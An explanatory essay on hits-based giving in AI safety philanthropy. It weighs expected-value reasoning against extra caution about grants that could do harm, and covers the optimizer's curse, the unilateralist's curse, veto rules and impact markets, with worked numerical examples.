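# Speculative grants that can do harm, and the unilateralist's curse among funders

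## How funding for rare successes works, and what changes when a grant can do harm

Hits-based giving is an approach to philanthropy in which a funder pays for many projects that will probably fail, because a few large successes should outweigh the failures. Much of the private funding for AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophes, follows this approach. Some grants can do harm. For instance, a grant might speed up the development of a dangerous technology or turn a political party against the cause it was meant to help. The usual case for hits-based giving leaves out such harm and counts only the money lost when a grant fails. Funders and philosophers disagree about how to treat grants that could do harm, and about whether funders who decide independently will make too many of them.

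### Why a funder would back probable failures

Holden Karnofsky set out the argument in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), the grantmaking organisation he then led. He wrote that the organisation would support work "more than 90% likely to fail" as long as the expected value was high enough. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A raffle ticket with a one in fifty chance of winning $100 has an expected value of $2.

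Karnofsky gives the example of two $1 million grants. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, so its expected value is also 500 deaths prevented (0.1 × 5,000). A funder who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer either. If the second grant had a 10% chance of preventing 6,000 deaths instead, that funder should choose it, even though it would probably accomplish nothing.

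Karnofsky's evidence that such gambles are worthwhile is mostly historical. The Rockefeller Foundation funded the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, a rise in crop yields in poor countries that many credit with saving over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick alone paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. One success of that size could make up for many failures. Karnofsky concedes that survivorship bias may affect his evidence, since people remember the winners and forget the philanthropists whose bets failed, though he thinks the pool of comparable philanthropists was small. He also says he chose his examples for the size of their impact, regardless of whether it was good. In one of them, conservative donors spent years building a legal movement that profoundly changed the American legal profession, and readers will disagree about whether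 the change was for the better.

The other support is an analogy with venture capital, where investors buy stakes in young companies and expect a handful of them to produce most of the profit. *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, a post on the forum of effective altruism (a movement that seeks the most beneficial uses of money and time), reports that in the best-performing funds, about 20% of investments produced about 90% of the returns. These funds lost money on a larger share of their investments than average funds did, but they came out ahead because their biggest winners returned roughly 70 times the stake, compared with 20 times in average funds.

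The analogy holds only if philanthropic hits are comparably large. If a hit does ten times as much good as the best proven charity, one grant in ten must be a hit just to match that charity. The post cites a 2018 comparison by the research group Rethink Priorities in which four of seven vaccine-development programmes looked considerably less cost-effective than the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity with strong evidence behind it. So funding for rare successes can do less good than funding a proven charity, even if no grant does harm.

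Going against expert opinion is part of the method. If an idea has strong evidence and expert agreement behind it, somebody has probably funded it already, and another grant adds little. The largest successes should therefore lie among ideas that most informed people doubt or overlook. Karnofsky still wants grantmakers to know a field deeply, and he would take it as a bad sign if no expert shared their view. But where experts disagree, a funder must be ready to side with some of them. He would also keep the number of decision-makers small, because compromises among many people tend to be defensible but are seldom extraordinary. He is more optimistic about a world in which individuals pursue the ideas that excite them than about one in which they must first reach consensus.

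*Hits-Based Giving*, Coefficient Giving's current statement of its method, keeps that preference. Senior leadership still approves grants but in practice often defers to the staff who know a cause best, and one grant went from proposal to approval in three days.

### The assumption about the worst outcome

In Karnofsky's example, the bad result is "accomplishing nothing", which leaves the funder $1 million poorer and the world unchanged. *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* also treats a miss as a donation that returns little. Its reasons for doubt concern how often hits come and how much charities differ in effectiveness. A reader objected in a comment underneath that a limited company cannot be worth less than nothing to its shareholders, however much damage it does, and that a prospector cannot find a negative amount of gold. But a philanthropist can fund something that raises the chance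 of a catastrophe.

Limited liability makes risk itself attractive to investors because it caps their losses. If a project is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, an investor with limited liability counts the bad outcome as zero, so the project is worth 5 on average. If the outcomes are +100 or −100 instead, the average rises to 50, but only because someone else absorbs the larger loss. For a funder who counts the harm in full, the average is zero in both cases.

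The possibility of harm also weakens the case for ignoring other people's doubts. A funder who backs an idea that everyone else rejects risks only its own money if the worst result is waste, but if the idea might do damage, it also risks other people's welfare, and the other funders' refusal may be a warning. When any one of several well-meaning funders can act alone, the most optimistic of them tends to determine whether a project goes ahead, so harmful projects go ahead too often. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

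Hits-based funders have considered the risk of harm. Karnofsky asked grantmakers to consider the "worst plausible case", meaning how much damage a project could do if it were misguided, and to decide on that basis how cautiously to proceed. Coefficient Giving now says that nearly all ambitious grants carry some chance of a negative outcome, and it looks for projects whose worst case is "acceptable". It also suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic. Its statement leaves open how bad an acceptable worst case may be and how to weigh a large gain against it. The disappointments it lists are all harmless: malaria research that has not yet saved lives, pandemic-preparedness funding that never won authorisation, and science projects that stalled.

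Funders still use the older picture. When EA Funds, which makes grants from pooled donations, announced a new AI fund in August 2026, it told donors to expect "no or modest returns" from most grants, with an occasional large success to make up for the rest.

### Counterfactual effect, negative tail and sign uncertainty

A net-negative grant is one that leaves the world worse than if the funder had not made it, apart from the money spent. The definition depends on the grant's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happens with the grant and what would have happened without it. Karnofsky warned that a grant that suits another foundation may only get the work funded a little sooner. The same reasoning applies to harm. A funder adds little damage by paying for a harmful project that others would have financed anyway, but is responsible for nearly all of the damage if everyone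 else had turned the project down.

The second case may be more common in practice. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a careers guide from the charity 80,000 Hours, which Coefficient Giving largely funds, warns new grantmakers that some of the proposals still looking for money are ones other funders passed over for good reasons, a problem known as adverse selection.

The negative tail of a grant is the set of unlikely but very harmful outcomes it might cause. Suppose that Karnofsky's risky grant keeps its 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths but also has a 1% chance of causing 50,000. Its expected value falls from 500 deaths prevented to zero, since 0.1 × 5,000 − 0.01 × 50,000 = 0. A funder who made a hundred such grants, each independent of the others, would still have about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of never seeing the disaster. In that case, the funder would see about ten great successes and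 no harm, and would probably conclude that the method worked.

Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether a grant's overall effect is good or bad. A parent who forbids a teenager to see a certain friend faces the same uncertainty, because the ban may end the friendship or strengthen it. Sign uncertainty is different from a negative tail, which is a chance of serious harm. A grant can have a negative tail and still be clearly worth making, just as most surgery is worth doing despite its risks.

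Funders have described an example from AI policy. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen quote a 2020 passage by Luke Muehlhauser, who ran their organisation's AI governance grants. He wrote that tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or might increase it by favouring AI development in states with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might help by making the world richer and its politics less zero-sum, or hurt by leaving less time to prepare. The organisation responded by funding research, institutions and training, and by giving money to people who disagreed with one another.

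It is also uncertain whether grants for training do more good than harm. In 2019 the organisation gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a programme that prepares people for careers in AI safety. Its first cohort had five fellows. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, and its alumni make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies. The letter describes the grant as an early bet that paid off, and by the programme's own aims it did. But the number of alumni in work does not show whether able safety staff make AI companies more careful or mainly help them build and sell stronger systems sooner.

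### How an AI safety grant can do harm

The harms that critics and grantmakers worry about fall mostly under five heads.

- Money, staff or research results that reach an AI developer can cause capabilities acceleration, bringing forward the date at which more powerful AI systems exist.
- A safety funder's support can lend a developer credibility with recruits, regulators and the public, a charge that critics have made about Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI.
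- Research into dangerous capabilities, in virology or machine learning for example, can spread the very information that a malicious reader needs.
- Advocacy can provoke political opposition that would otherwise have stayed weak or unorganised.
- A poor project can crowd out better work by taking its staff, its audience or its good name.

Some grantmakers have told 80,000 Hours that they regret particular grants they consider harmful. The two kinds of case it gives are advocacy that caused a political backlash and low-quality research that discredited a promising approach. It names no grants, so outsiders cannot check whether the grantmakers were right about the cause. The political opposition, for example, may have arisen anyway.

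Crowding out is the hardest of these harms to see, because the project itself may hurt no one. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) praised researchers who had taken on ambitious safety projects that failed, except when the work was likely to be actively harmful. A commenter, Buck, replied that mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers, had probably been bad for the field overall because of what its researchers could have done instead. If so, grants for such work could do net harm even if none of the projects had a bad result. But the claim depends on a guess about what those researchers would otherwise have done, and someone could use the same kind of guess to argue against almost any popular line of research.

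### Who the funders are

Perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide make these decisions, according to Hazell's *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026). The largest funder is Coefficient Giving. Its leaders write in Stanford Social Innovation Review that it began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures remains its largest partner. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which draws on the recommendations of several evaluators. The Long-Term Future Fund specialised in small, speculative projects and made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million, between 2017 and its closure in August 2026. EA Funds has launched the Transformative AI Fund to take over much of its work. On Manifund, a regranting platform, individuals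 receive a budget and recommend grants on their own judgment. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held interests in the company worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and gave about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The newest donors are founders and employees of AI companies, including Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

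### Where opinions divide

There are five competing views on what these funders should do. The first is that a funder should count possible harm like any other outcome and choose the highest expected value, however risky the grant. The second gives possible harm extra weight, so that a large gain does not automatically cancel an equally large loss. The third is that for many grants nobody can know whether the overall effect will be good or bad, so both calculations are of little use. The fourth, held by people who take the unilateralist's curse seriously, is that a funder should defer to its peers when they have turned a project down as dangerous. The fifth is that funders should act independently, because deference allows one timid funder, or one mistake that all of them share, to stop good work.

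The disagreement is partly about values, but much of it is about facts, such as whether grants made for the sake of safety sped up AI, and whether paying for AI policy work provokes a backlash large enough to cancel its gains. Funders of dangerous research in other fields faced similar choices earlier, and their record is evidence of how well anyone foresees this kind of harm. The disagreement also depends on whether funders who consult one another catch mistakes or copy them, and whether a bad grant is more likely to get through when one funder dominates a field or when many act independently.

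## The case for maximising expected value even when grants can do harm

A funder who maximises expected value subtracts a grant's expected harm from its expected benefit, and makes the grant if the result is positive and higher than the money could achieve elsewhere. *Hits or misses based giving* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a calculation of this kind, in which the wellbeing a grant might destroy is subtracted from the wellbeing it might create. The post leaves open whether losses should count for more than equal gains, whereas a funder who simply maximises expected value counts them equally.

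### A worked example

Suppose a grant has a 90% chance of no effect, a 9% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 1% chance of doing 500. Its expected value is 0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 500 = 5.9. Now suppose that part of the 90% is instead a chance of doing 200 units of harm.

| Chance of −200 | Chance of no effect | Chance of +10 | Chance of +500 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 9% | 1% | 5.9 |
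| 2% | 88% | 9% | 1% | 1.9 |
| 3% | 87% | 9% | 1% | −0.1 |

At 2% the grant may still be worth making, but at 3% it is not, because the break-even point is 2.95%. Both rows have the same best and worst cases, so a funder who looked only at those would see no difference between the two grants. Coefficient Giving often uses those two cases in place of the full calculation.

### The cost of saying no

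If the chance of harm is 2%, a funder who declines the grant and leaves the money idle gives up 1.9 units of good on average. Hardly anyone notices such a loss. The philosopher MacAskill (2022), one of the founders of effective altruism, observes in *Effective altruism and the current funding situation* that critics attack organisations for their mistakes but almost never attack anyone for failing to found one that should have existed. He accepted that a project meant to do good can do "basically unbounded" harm, but still thought his movement was more likely to fail through too little ambition than through causing damage.

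A rule against any chance of serious harm would sacrifice a lot of expected value. If the chance of −200 were one in a thousand, the grant would have an expected value of 5.7, yet the rule would reject it in favour of a grant certain to do one unit of good. Almost every ambitious grant carries some risk, so the rule would exclude most of the projects that hits-based funders exist to support. In his essay for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky rejects any principle that would systematically discourage the largest successes, however sensible it may be elsewhere. The contraceptive pill was highly controversial when Katharine McCormick paid for the research, and he thinks that is why governments and other funders neglected it.

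Karnofsky applies the same reasoning to his own work. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he puts the odds that such work does more good than harm only slightly above even, and still calls AI safety a great cause. Expected value can support that view, since a 51% chance of +1,000 and a 49% chance of −1,000 is worth +20 on average. If the odds are reversed, the average is −20. Whether anyone can know which odds are correct is a separate dispute.

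Some funders would accept a lower expected value to reduce the chance of doing harm themselves. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) argues that this caution conflicts with wanting the world to be better. For example, a region might face an even chance of a bad year, worth 0, or a good year, worth 10. A grant would raise the bad year to 11 but reduce the good one to 0. The region would then have an even chance of 0 or 11 instead of 0 or 10, which is plainly better. But a funder that counts its own harm double would refuse to make the grant, because it would see an even chance of gaining 11 or losing 20.

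Such caution can also lead a group of funders to do less good than it could. Suppose that 100 funders can each make a separate grant with an even chance of +3 or −2. A funder who counts harm double will decline, because the possible loss then counts as 4, which outweighs the possible gain of 3. If all 100 made their grants, the expected gain would be 50 units, and the world would have about a 97% chance of ending up better off.

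This argument applies to funders who worry about their own contribution. Greaves and her co-authors claim only that such a worry is not benevolence, not that it is always morally wrong. A funder who worries instead that the world as a whole might go very badly can give extra weight to harm for that reason, and the argument does not apply to them.

### How little a track record reveals

In the worked example, the decision depends on whether 2% or 3% of grants do harm. A funder with 100 such grants should expect two harmful ones at the lower rate and three at the higher, and luck easily hides the difference. If the funder took three or more harmful grants as a sign of the higher rate, it would be wrong about 32% of the time when the true rate was 2% and about 42% of the time when it was 3%. A conventional statistical test would need roughly 1,400 grants to tell the two rates apart reliably,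 and the Long-Term Future Fund made only about 820 in its whole existence.

Smaller funders learn even less. If 3% of grants do harm, a funder with 30 grants has about a 40% chance (0.97^30) of having seen no harm. These figures also assume that people recognise harm when it happens, which is optimistic for research or policy work whose effects take years to appear.

The chance of a great success is just as hard to check. If the chance of +500 is 0.6% rather than 1%, the grant with a 2% risk of harm also falls to −0.1. MacAskill points out that when rare successes produce most of the value, an organisation's record is probably missing the largest ones, so its past average probably understates the true average. Rare disasters are probably missing too, so a clean record probably understates the harm.

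A funder can still maximise expected value. If 2% and 3% seem equally likely, the grant is worth 0.9 on average, halfway between 1.9 and −0.1. Whether to make the grant then depends on what else the money could do. Coefficient Giving makes that comparison using a "bar", the minimum expected return that justifies a grant. A bar of 1 would rule this grant out.

### Why more grants may not reduce the risk

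When harm is possible, a small grant can cause a loss far larger than its cost. MacAskill imagines 100 grants of $100,000 each, of which 99 achieve nothing. The other one reveals a way to spend $100 million that does 20% more good than the funder's next-best use of it. The funder has spent $10 million to gain the equivalent of $20 million. But if one of the 99 failures did enough harm to offset $10 million of good grants, it would cancel the entire net gain of $10 million.

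Looking for large successes also makes such harms more likely. Suppose that cautious and ambitious projects are both worth zero on average, but the standard deviation (a measure of spread) is 1 for cautious projects and 10 for ambitious ones. If the values follow a bell curve, about 16% of the ambitious projects do at least 10 units of good and another 16% do at least 10 units of harm, while almost none of the cautious ones do either. A funder looking for the very good projects will come across very harmful ones just as often, and will gain on average only if it can tell them apart.

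The way funders reward success can make the problem worse. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, a 2022 forum post, discusses a system in which investors back a charitable project early and sell their share of the credit to a funder if it turns out well. Like shareholders with limited liability, these investors count a disaster as zero. In the worked example, they would value the grant at 5.9 even if the chance of harm were 10%, when its real expected value would be −14.1. Commenters proposed that projects post collateral or buy insurance against the harm they might do. The team building such a market replied that buyers should pay only for projects that also looked good and safe beforehand but, according to the post, probably not all of them would. A foundation would create the same incentive if it promoted staff for their successes and ignored the harm they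 did.

The usual advice to funders who take risks is to make many grants. Lewars (2026), in *Most donors get risk wrong*, calculates that if 4% of grants are hits, a donor who makes five has an 82% chance of getting none. He recommends pooled funds, one of which he runs. He also tells donors to distinguish failures, which they should expect, from mistakes such as grants that do more harm than good. But making more grants raises the chance of harm as well as the chance of a hit. If 4% of grants are hits and 3% do harm, a funder who makes 100 has a 98% chance of at least one hit and a 95% chance of at least one harmful grant.

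Spreading money over more grants doesn't change the average result of each one and only makes the total more predictable. Snowden (2015), in *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences a good reason...*, concludes that risk aversion is unjustified for altruistic aims, so a donor making a single donation should give it all to one charity. Predictability also improves slowly. A funder who made 100 independent grants like the one with a 2% risk of harm would still have about a 40% chance of doing no net good, and would need to make thousands to be nearly sure of doing net good.

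The averaging fails altogether if one harm is irreversible and falls on everyone. If a grant helps to cause a global catastrophe, the successes of other grants cannot make up for it, because the people they helped are among the victims. Thirty grants that each carried an independent 3% risk of catastrophe would together carry a 60% risk. Dividing the money into smaller grants would help only if it made each grant less dangerous. Someone maximising expected value must therefore count everything the catastrophe would destroy, including the good that other grants have done, and cannot judge each grant as if the rest of the portfolio were safe.

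### The optimizer's curse

Picking the grants with the highest estimates introduces another error. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option that looks best turns out worse than estimated, on average. This happens even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that the errors for any one option average out to zero. An option ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the evaluator happened to overrate it.

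Smith and Winkler's simplest example, which the forum entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes, has three options that are all worth exactly zero. The evaluator's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With 30 options it averages about 2, according to *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. The overestimate shrinks when one option is much better than the others, though more slowly than the original paper reported. Their 2007 correction fixed a simulation error, which raised the average overestimate from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart.

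The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that choosing the option with the highest estimate is not a bad decision, and that the mistake is to believe the estimate. This supports funding the grant with the highest estimate if the estimates are equally reliable and the funder has to choose one. But a funder can also decline them all, so an inflated estimate can lead it to fund a grant it would otherwise decline.

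Suppose the three options are each truly worth −0.5. The highest estimate will average +0.35, and about two-thirds of the time at least one option will look better than funding nothing. With 30 such proposals, the funder will almost certainly find one that looks worth funding, and whichever it picks will do harm. If the true values could not fall below zero, the same mistake would only waste money.

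This gets worse when some estimates are less reliable than others, because those with the largest errors are the most likely to rank highest. A commenter on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu to argue that the option that looks best can then predictably be the wrong choice. Speculative projects usually have the least reliable estimates.

MacAskill's 2022 essay shows how much one unreliable figure can matter. He estimated that effective altruism had spent about $200 million on its own growth and gained more than $30 billion in potential donations, a return of 150 to 1. Most of the potential donations were from the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. MacAskill warned that FTX might crash, and thought the return would be well above 10 to 1 even for someone who doubted such a success could happen again. Six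 months later FTX collapsed, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The estimate left out the possibility that the movement's biggest success would do serious harm.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what is known about similar projects:

corrected estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × average value of similar projects

Here α = 1 / (1 + (standard deviation of errors ÷ standard deviation of true values)²), so a less reliable estimate gets less weight. Suppose that projects of a certain kind are worth −1 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and that the errors have a standard deviation of 4. Then α is 0.2, and a proposal with an estimate of +3 has a corrected value of 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.2. The funder should turn down this proposal and any other of its kind with an estimate below +4. If the average were zero or higher, the correction would never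 make a positive estimate negative, so it matters a great deal whether projects of that kind do good or harm on average.

Companies that run many experiments can estimate these quantities from data. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, 2026) reports that a related method reduced the bias in real experiments at Meta. Grantmakers seldom learn the true value of even one grant, so they have to guess the average and the size of their errors.

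### Whether the probabilities are good enough to use

That difficulty underlies a broader objection. Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* (2019), by a former analyst at GiveWell, argues that the probabilities attached to speculative projects are too hazy to support calculations like these. A "wrong-way reduction" replaces a messy problem with a neat one that is even harder to solve. For example, the correction above requires a funder who cannot tell whether a proposal is good to first work out how good all similar proposals are.

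Defenders of expected value reply that every other rule relies on probabilities too, without stating them. A funder that refuses grants that could "plausibly" do serious harm has to decide how likely harm must be to count as plausible. If it accepts the other figures in the worked example but refuses the grant for fear of the −200, it is acting as though the chance of harm were above 2.95%. If it believes the chance is only 1%, it must be counting harm about three times as heavily as good. When the numbers are stated, colleagues can at least challenge them and compare them with later results. Coefficient Giving asks its grant investigators to forecast the odds of success and then tracks those forecasts.

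I think the reply is right that funders cannot avoid judging how likely harm is, but their explicit estimates may still not be accurate enough to beat a simple rule.

 

When estimates are very noisy, following a fixed rule, such as never paying to publish instructions for making a pathogen, may do more good on average than judging each case separately. If so, a funder who wants to maximise expected value should follow the rule. In his essay, Karnofsky similarly rules out deception and coercion, even in pursuit of a hit, and writes that people who were sure of their unconventional ideas have done a great deal of harm by violating ordinary ethics. Coefficient Giving also suspects that it is too optimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to sometimes prefer a safer grant to a riskier one with a higher estimate.

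## The case for giving possible harm extra weight

A funder that maximises expected value may adopt cautious rules because it distrusts its own estimates. Other funders would be cautious even if they trusted their estimates, because they think that a loss should count for more than an equal gain, or that some risks of harm are too high to take for any gain.

Suppose a grant has a 70% chance of no effect, a 20% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 10% chance of doing 150 units of harm. Its expected value is 0.2 × 100 − 0.1 × 150 = +5 units, so a funder who maximises expected value makes the grant unless the money could do more good elsewhere.

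### Reasons for caution

Some harm is irreversible, so a funder who supports a harmful project may be unable to repair the damage, whereas one who wrongly turns down a project can often support it a year later. 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, which Wiblin and Lempel first published in 2018, gives an example from the charity's own early years. The charity promoted "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate, partly because the idea brought easy publicity. It was never sure this was the best option and later said several times that most people should not do it, but many people still think it is the charity's main recommendation.

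A small field can also lose its reputation through one bad project. 80,000 Hours describes an enthusiast who visits every likely donor with a half-formed idea. The donors turn it down and become less willing to meet the next person who proposes something similar. Global health is large and well established enough to survive such mistakes, but the danger is greater in fields with no settled reputation, little feedback, no expert consensus, or opponents who can exploit an error. 80,000 Hours thinks policy and strategy for transformative AI may be the riskiest area it recommends. Dalton and Vollmer, in *How to avoid accidentally having a negative impact with your project*, add that the first people to speak about an idea such as AI safety shape how others discuss it, so a poor advocate can do harm by speaking first in place of a better one.

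Irreversibility and reputation are reasons to expect more harm from a grant, and someone maximising expected value can include both in the −150. They don't show that a unit of harm should count for more than a unit of good. The arguments from consent and from the duty not to harm are meant to show that.

The funder and the applicant choose to take a risk, but the people it endangers usually have no say. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a hypothetical philanthropist whose grants make scientific institutions more effective. People become healthier and richer, but a discovery that lets individuals build new bioweapons also comes sooner. In that analysis, whether the grants were a mistake depends on how large the benefits and harms are. Someone who cares about consent would also ask whether the people who benefited were the ones who were harmed.

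Whether the same people bear the possible gains and losses can change the decision. In a 2021 comment on *Mogensen & MacAskill, 'The paralysis argument'*, Michael St Jules suggested several limits on the harm an action may do to any one person. One is that the action must not leave anyone's prospects worse on balance than if it had not taken place. The grant meets this condition if the same people share its possible gains and losses, because each of them can expect to benefit. If one group stands to gain and another to lose, the grant violates the condition, because the second group faces an expected loss of 15 units with nothing in return.

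Philosophers disagree about how much risk to take on behalf of others. In *Should we give to more than one charity?* (2019), Snowden argues against risk aversion in giving, but his argument covers only choices made for other people. Buchak (2026) argued in a conference talk that taking risks for another person is closely tied to distributing benefits and burdens among people. If she is right, anyone who gives priority to the worst-off when distributing benefits has some reason to give extra weight to the worst outcomes when taking risks for others.

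The duty not to harm is part of everyday morality. *The paralysis argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) discusses a case from the philosopher Philippa Foot. A driver racing to save five people from the tide can reach them only by a narrow path where someone is walking. Most people think it would be wrong to run that person over. Part of the explanation is that doing harm is worse than allowing it. But the driver who kills the one also actively helps the five, so the judgment requires a second principle, that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons to benefit them by the same amount. A funder who accepts both principles will not treat 100 units of good as cancelling 100 units of harm.

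A funder can't easily escape responsibility for harm by saying that the grantee would be the one to do it. MacAskill and Mogensen find a similar defence implausible, namely that people are not responsible for harm that comes about through the free choices of others. The defence is especially weak for a funder, who selects a particular project and pays for it after considering what might go wrong.

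### The same grant under different rules

Funders can turn these concerns into several rules, which give different answers for the example grant. The last rule in the table applies Smith and Winkler's correction with equal weights. Its "prior mean" is the average value of similar projects.

| Rule | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected value | 20 − 15 = +5 | Fund |
| Count losses double | 20 − 30 = −10 | Decline |
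| Accept at most a 5% chance of harm | The chance is 10% | Decline |
| Fund if help is more likely than harm | 20% against 10% | Fund |
| Average the estimate equally with a prior mean of −15 | (5 − 15) ÷ 2 = −5 | Decline |

Any weight above 1.33 on losses is enough to decline the grant, so a funder who counts losses double would decline it. The arguments for caution don't establish whether the weight should be 1.2, 2 or 10.

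The 5% cap ignores the size of the harm. It would allow a 4% chance of losing 10,000 units but forbid a 6% chance of losing one unit. A funder can fix this by capping only the chance of harm above a stated severity. But whether a project passes also depends on how the funder divides its grants. Two independent projects that each have a 4% chance of harm would pass separately, but a single grant covering both would fail because it has a 7.8% chance of harm.

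A rule of funding any grant that is more likely to help than harm requires little information, since the funder only has to judge which outcome is more probable. But the rule ignores the size of the harm, so it would still approve the example grant if the possible loss were 15,000 instead of 150.

The last rule gives harm no extra weight. It rests on a belief that projects of this kind do harm on average, and a funder that maximised expected value would also decline if it shared that belief and trusted its own estimate no more than the prior. If it weighted the two equally, its decision would change at a prior mean of −5. Evidence about similar projects could therefore resolve a disagreement over this rule, whereas whether to count losses double is partly a question of values.

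If the prior mean is zero, the correction multiplies an estimate by a positive fraction, which shrinks it without changing its sign. An estimate of +5 might fall to +0.5, but it stays positive. So a funder that suspects it exaggerates has reason to expect less good, but that suspicion is not by itself a reason to expect harm.

80,000 Hours recommends a simpler approach, which is to rule out options that might do great harm and choose the most promising of the rest. Its main reason is that when a large gain only just outweighs a large loss, the decision depends on details that the estimate probably gets wrong. In the example, raising the chance of harm from 10% to 14% changes the expected value from +5 to −1. The charity concedes that the options with the largest potential benefits often carry the largest risks, and that people must then weigh them more carefully. Speculative funders often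 face that situation, so the advice helps them least.

### Vetoes and staged payments

A funder can also rely on other people's objections. 80,000 Hours advises anyone with a risky project to discuss it with informed people and to drop it if a "significant minority" still expects it to do significant harm. It distinguishes this objection from doubts about whether the project will achieve much, which nearly every new idea attracts.

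The number of objections needed to stop a grant matters a great deal. Suppose a funder has five evaluators, each of whom independently objects to 60% of harmful projects and 10% of good ones. If one objection is enough, the funder rejects 99% of the harmful projects but also 41% of the good ones. If two are needed, it rejects 91% of the harmful projects and only 8% of the good ones. The second rule looks much better unless the harms are enormous, though both rules work less well if the evaluators share blind spots.

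A funder can also make a small first payment and continue only if the early results are reassuring. Suppose this lets the funder stop half of the harmful projects before they do damage. The chance of harm in the example falls to 5%, and the expected value rises to +12.5, or +5 with losses counted double. The grant also meets the 5% cap, so two of the cautious funders can support it. But if false alarms lead the funder to also stop a quarter of the projects that would have succeeded, the expected value is only +7.5, or zero with losses counted double.

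Before the project starts, the funder should write down the conditions for stopping. 80,000 Hours observes that people find it very hard to dismiss colleagues or abandon a strategy, even when they know it is going badly. Even then, staged payments work only if the warning comes before the damage. A researcher who publishes dangerous information, or an advocate who runs a clumsy media campaign, can do all the harm with the first payment. If one funder stops paying for a project that has gone wrong, another may take it over.

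### Fear of a bad outcome and fear of having caused one

A funder who wants the world to avoid terrible outcomes and a funder who wants to avoid causing harm itself can make opposite decisions about grants.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a disaster and a 90% chance that things go well. A preparedness grant would do 50 units of good in a disaster, but if things go well, the restrictions it promotes would do 4 units of harm by slowing useful work. A technology grant would do 4 units of good if things go well, but the technology would make a disaster 10 units worse. One funder counts any harm from its own grants double. Another counts all effects in a disaster, good or bad, five times, because it cares most about how bad the world might become.

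| Grant | In a disaster (10%) | Otherwise (90%) | Expected value | Own harm counted double | Disaster counted five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness | +50 | −4 | +1.4 | −2.2 | +21.4 |
| Technology | −10 | +4 | +2.6 | +1.6 | −1.4 |

Two funders who would both describe themselves as cautious can make opposite decisions about these grants. A funder worried about the harm it might cause declines the preparedness grant and makes the technology grant, while a funder worried about what happens to the world does the reverse.

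Greaves and colleagues call caution about one's own effect "difference-making risk aversion". They describe a donor choosing between a global health charity and work to prevent human extinction, where a donation to the extinction work will almost certainly change nothing. Many people choose global health and say they do so because they are averse to risk. That explanation makes sense only if they want to avoid making no difference. Someone who fears the worst outcomes for the world might have a stronger reason to support preventing extinction.

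But fear of the worst outcomes does not always favour that work. Pettigrew argues in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that if people should do whatever has the best consequences, and should give extra weight to the worst cases, they should sometimes prefer humanity to end sooner, because a long future might contain so much misery that it would be worse than extinction. Pettigrew notes that many readers will take this as a reason to reject the assumptions, and leaves the matter open. A funder therefore has to say which outcome it regards as the worst before it can say what caution requires.

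A third kind of caution concerns uncertainty about the probabilities. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* treats this "ambiguity aversion" separately from the other two. If the chance of harm in the original example could be anywhere from 5% to 15%, the expected value could range from +12.5 to −2.5. A funder who judges grants by their lowest plausible expected value would decline this one, even though the middle of the range is still +5.

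### How paying for results can defeat caution

A dangerous project that careful funders refuse can still go ahead because someone else hopes to be paid for its success. This can happen under retroactive funding, where a funder pays for work after it has proved valuable, sometimes by buying out earlier investors. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) studies the votes that the blockchain project Optimism already uses to reward past work.

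Ofer and Cotton-Barratt warn in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* that these investors count harm as zero. If foundations will pay $10,000 for each unit of good, an investor in the original example has a 20% chance of receiving $1 million, so shares in the project are worth $200,000, however much harm it might do.

Ordinary funding can also go wrong if a single funder is too optimistic, but at least one person must believe that the project will do more good than harm. With retroactive funding, an investor can expect the project to do harm and still expect a profit. Careful buyers cannot solve the problem by staying away, because the price depends on what the most eager future buyer will pay.

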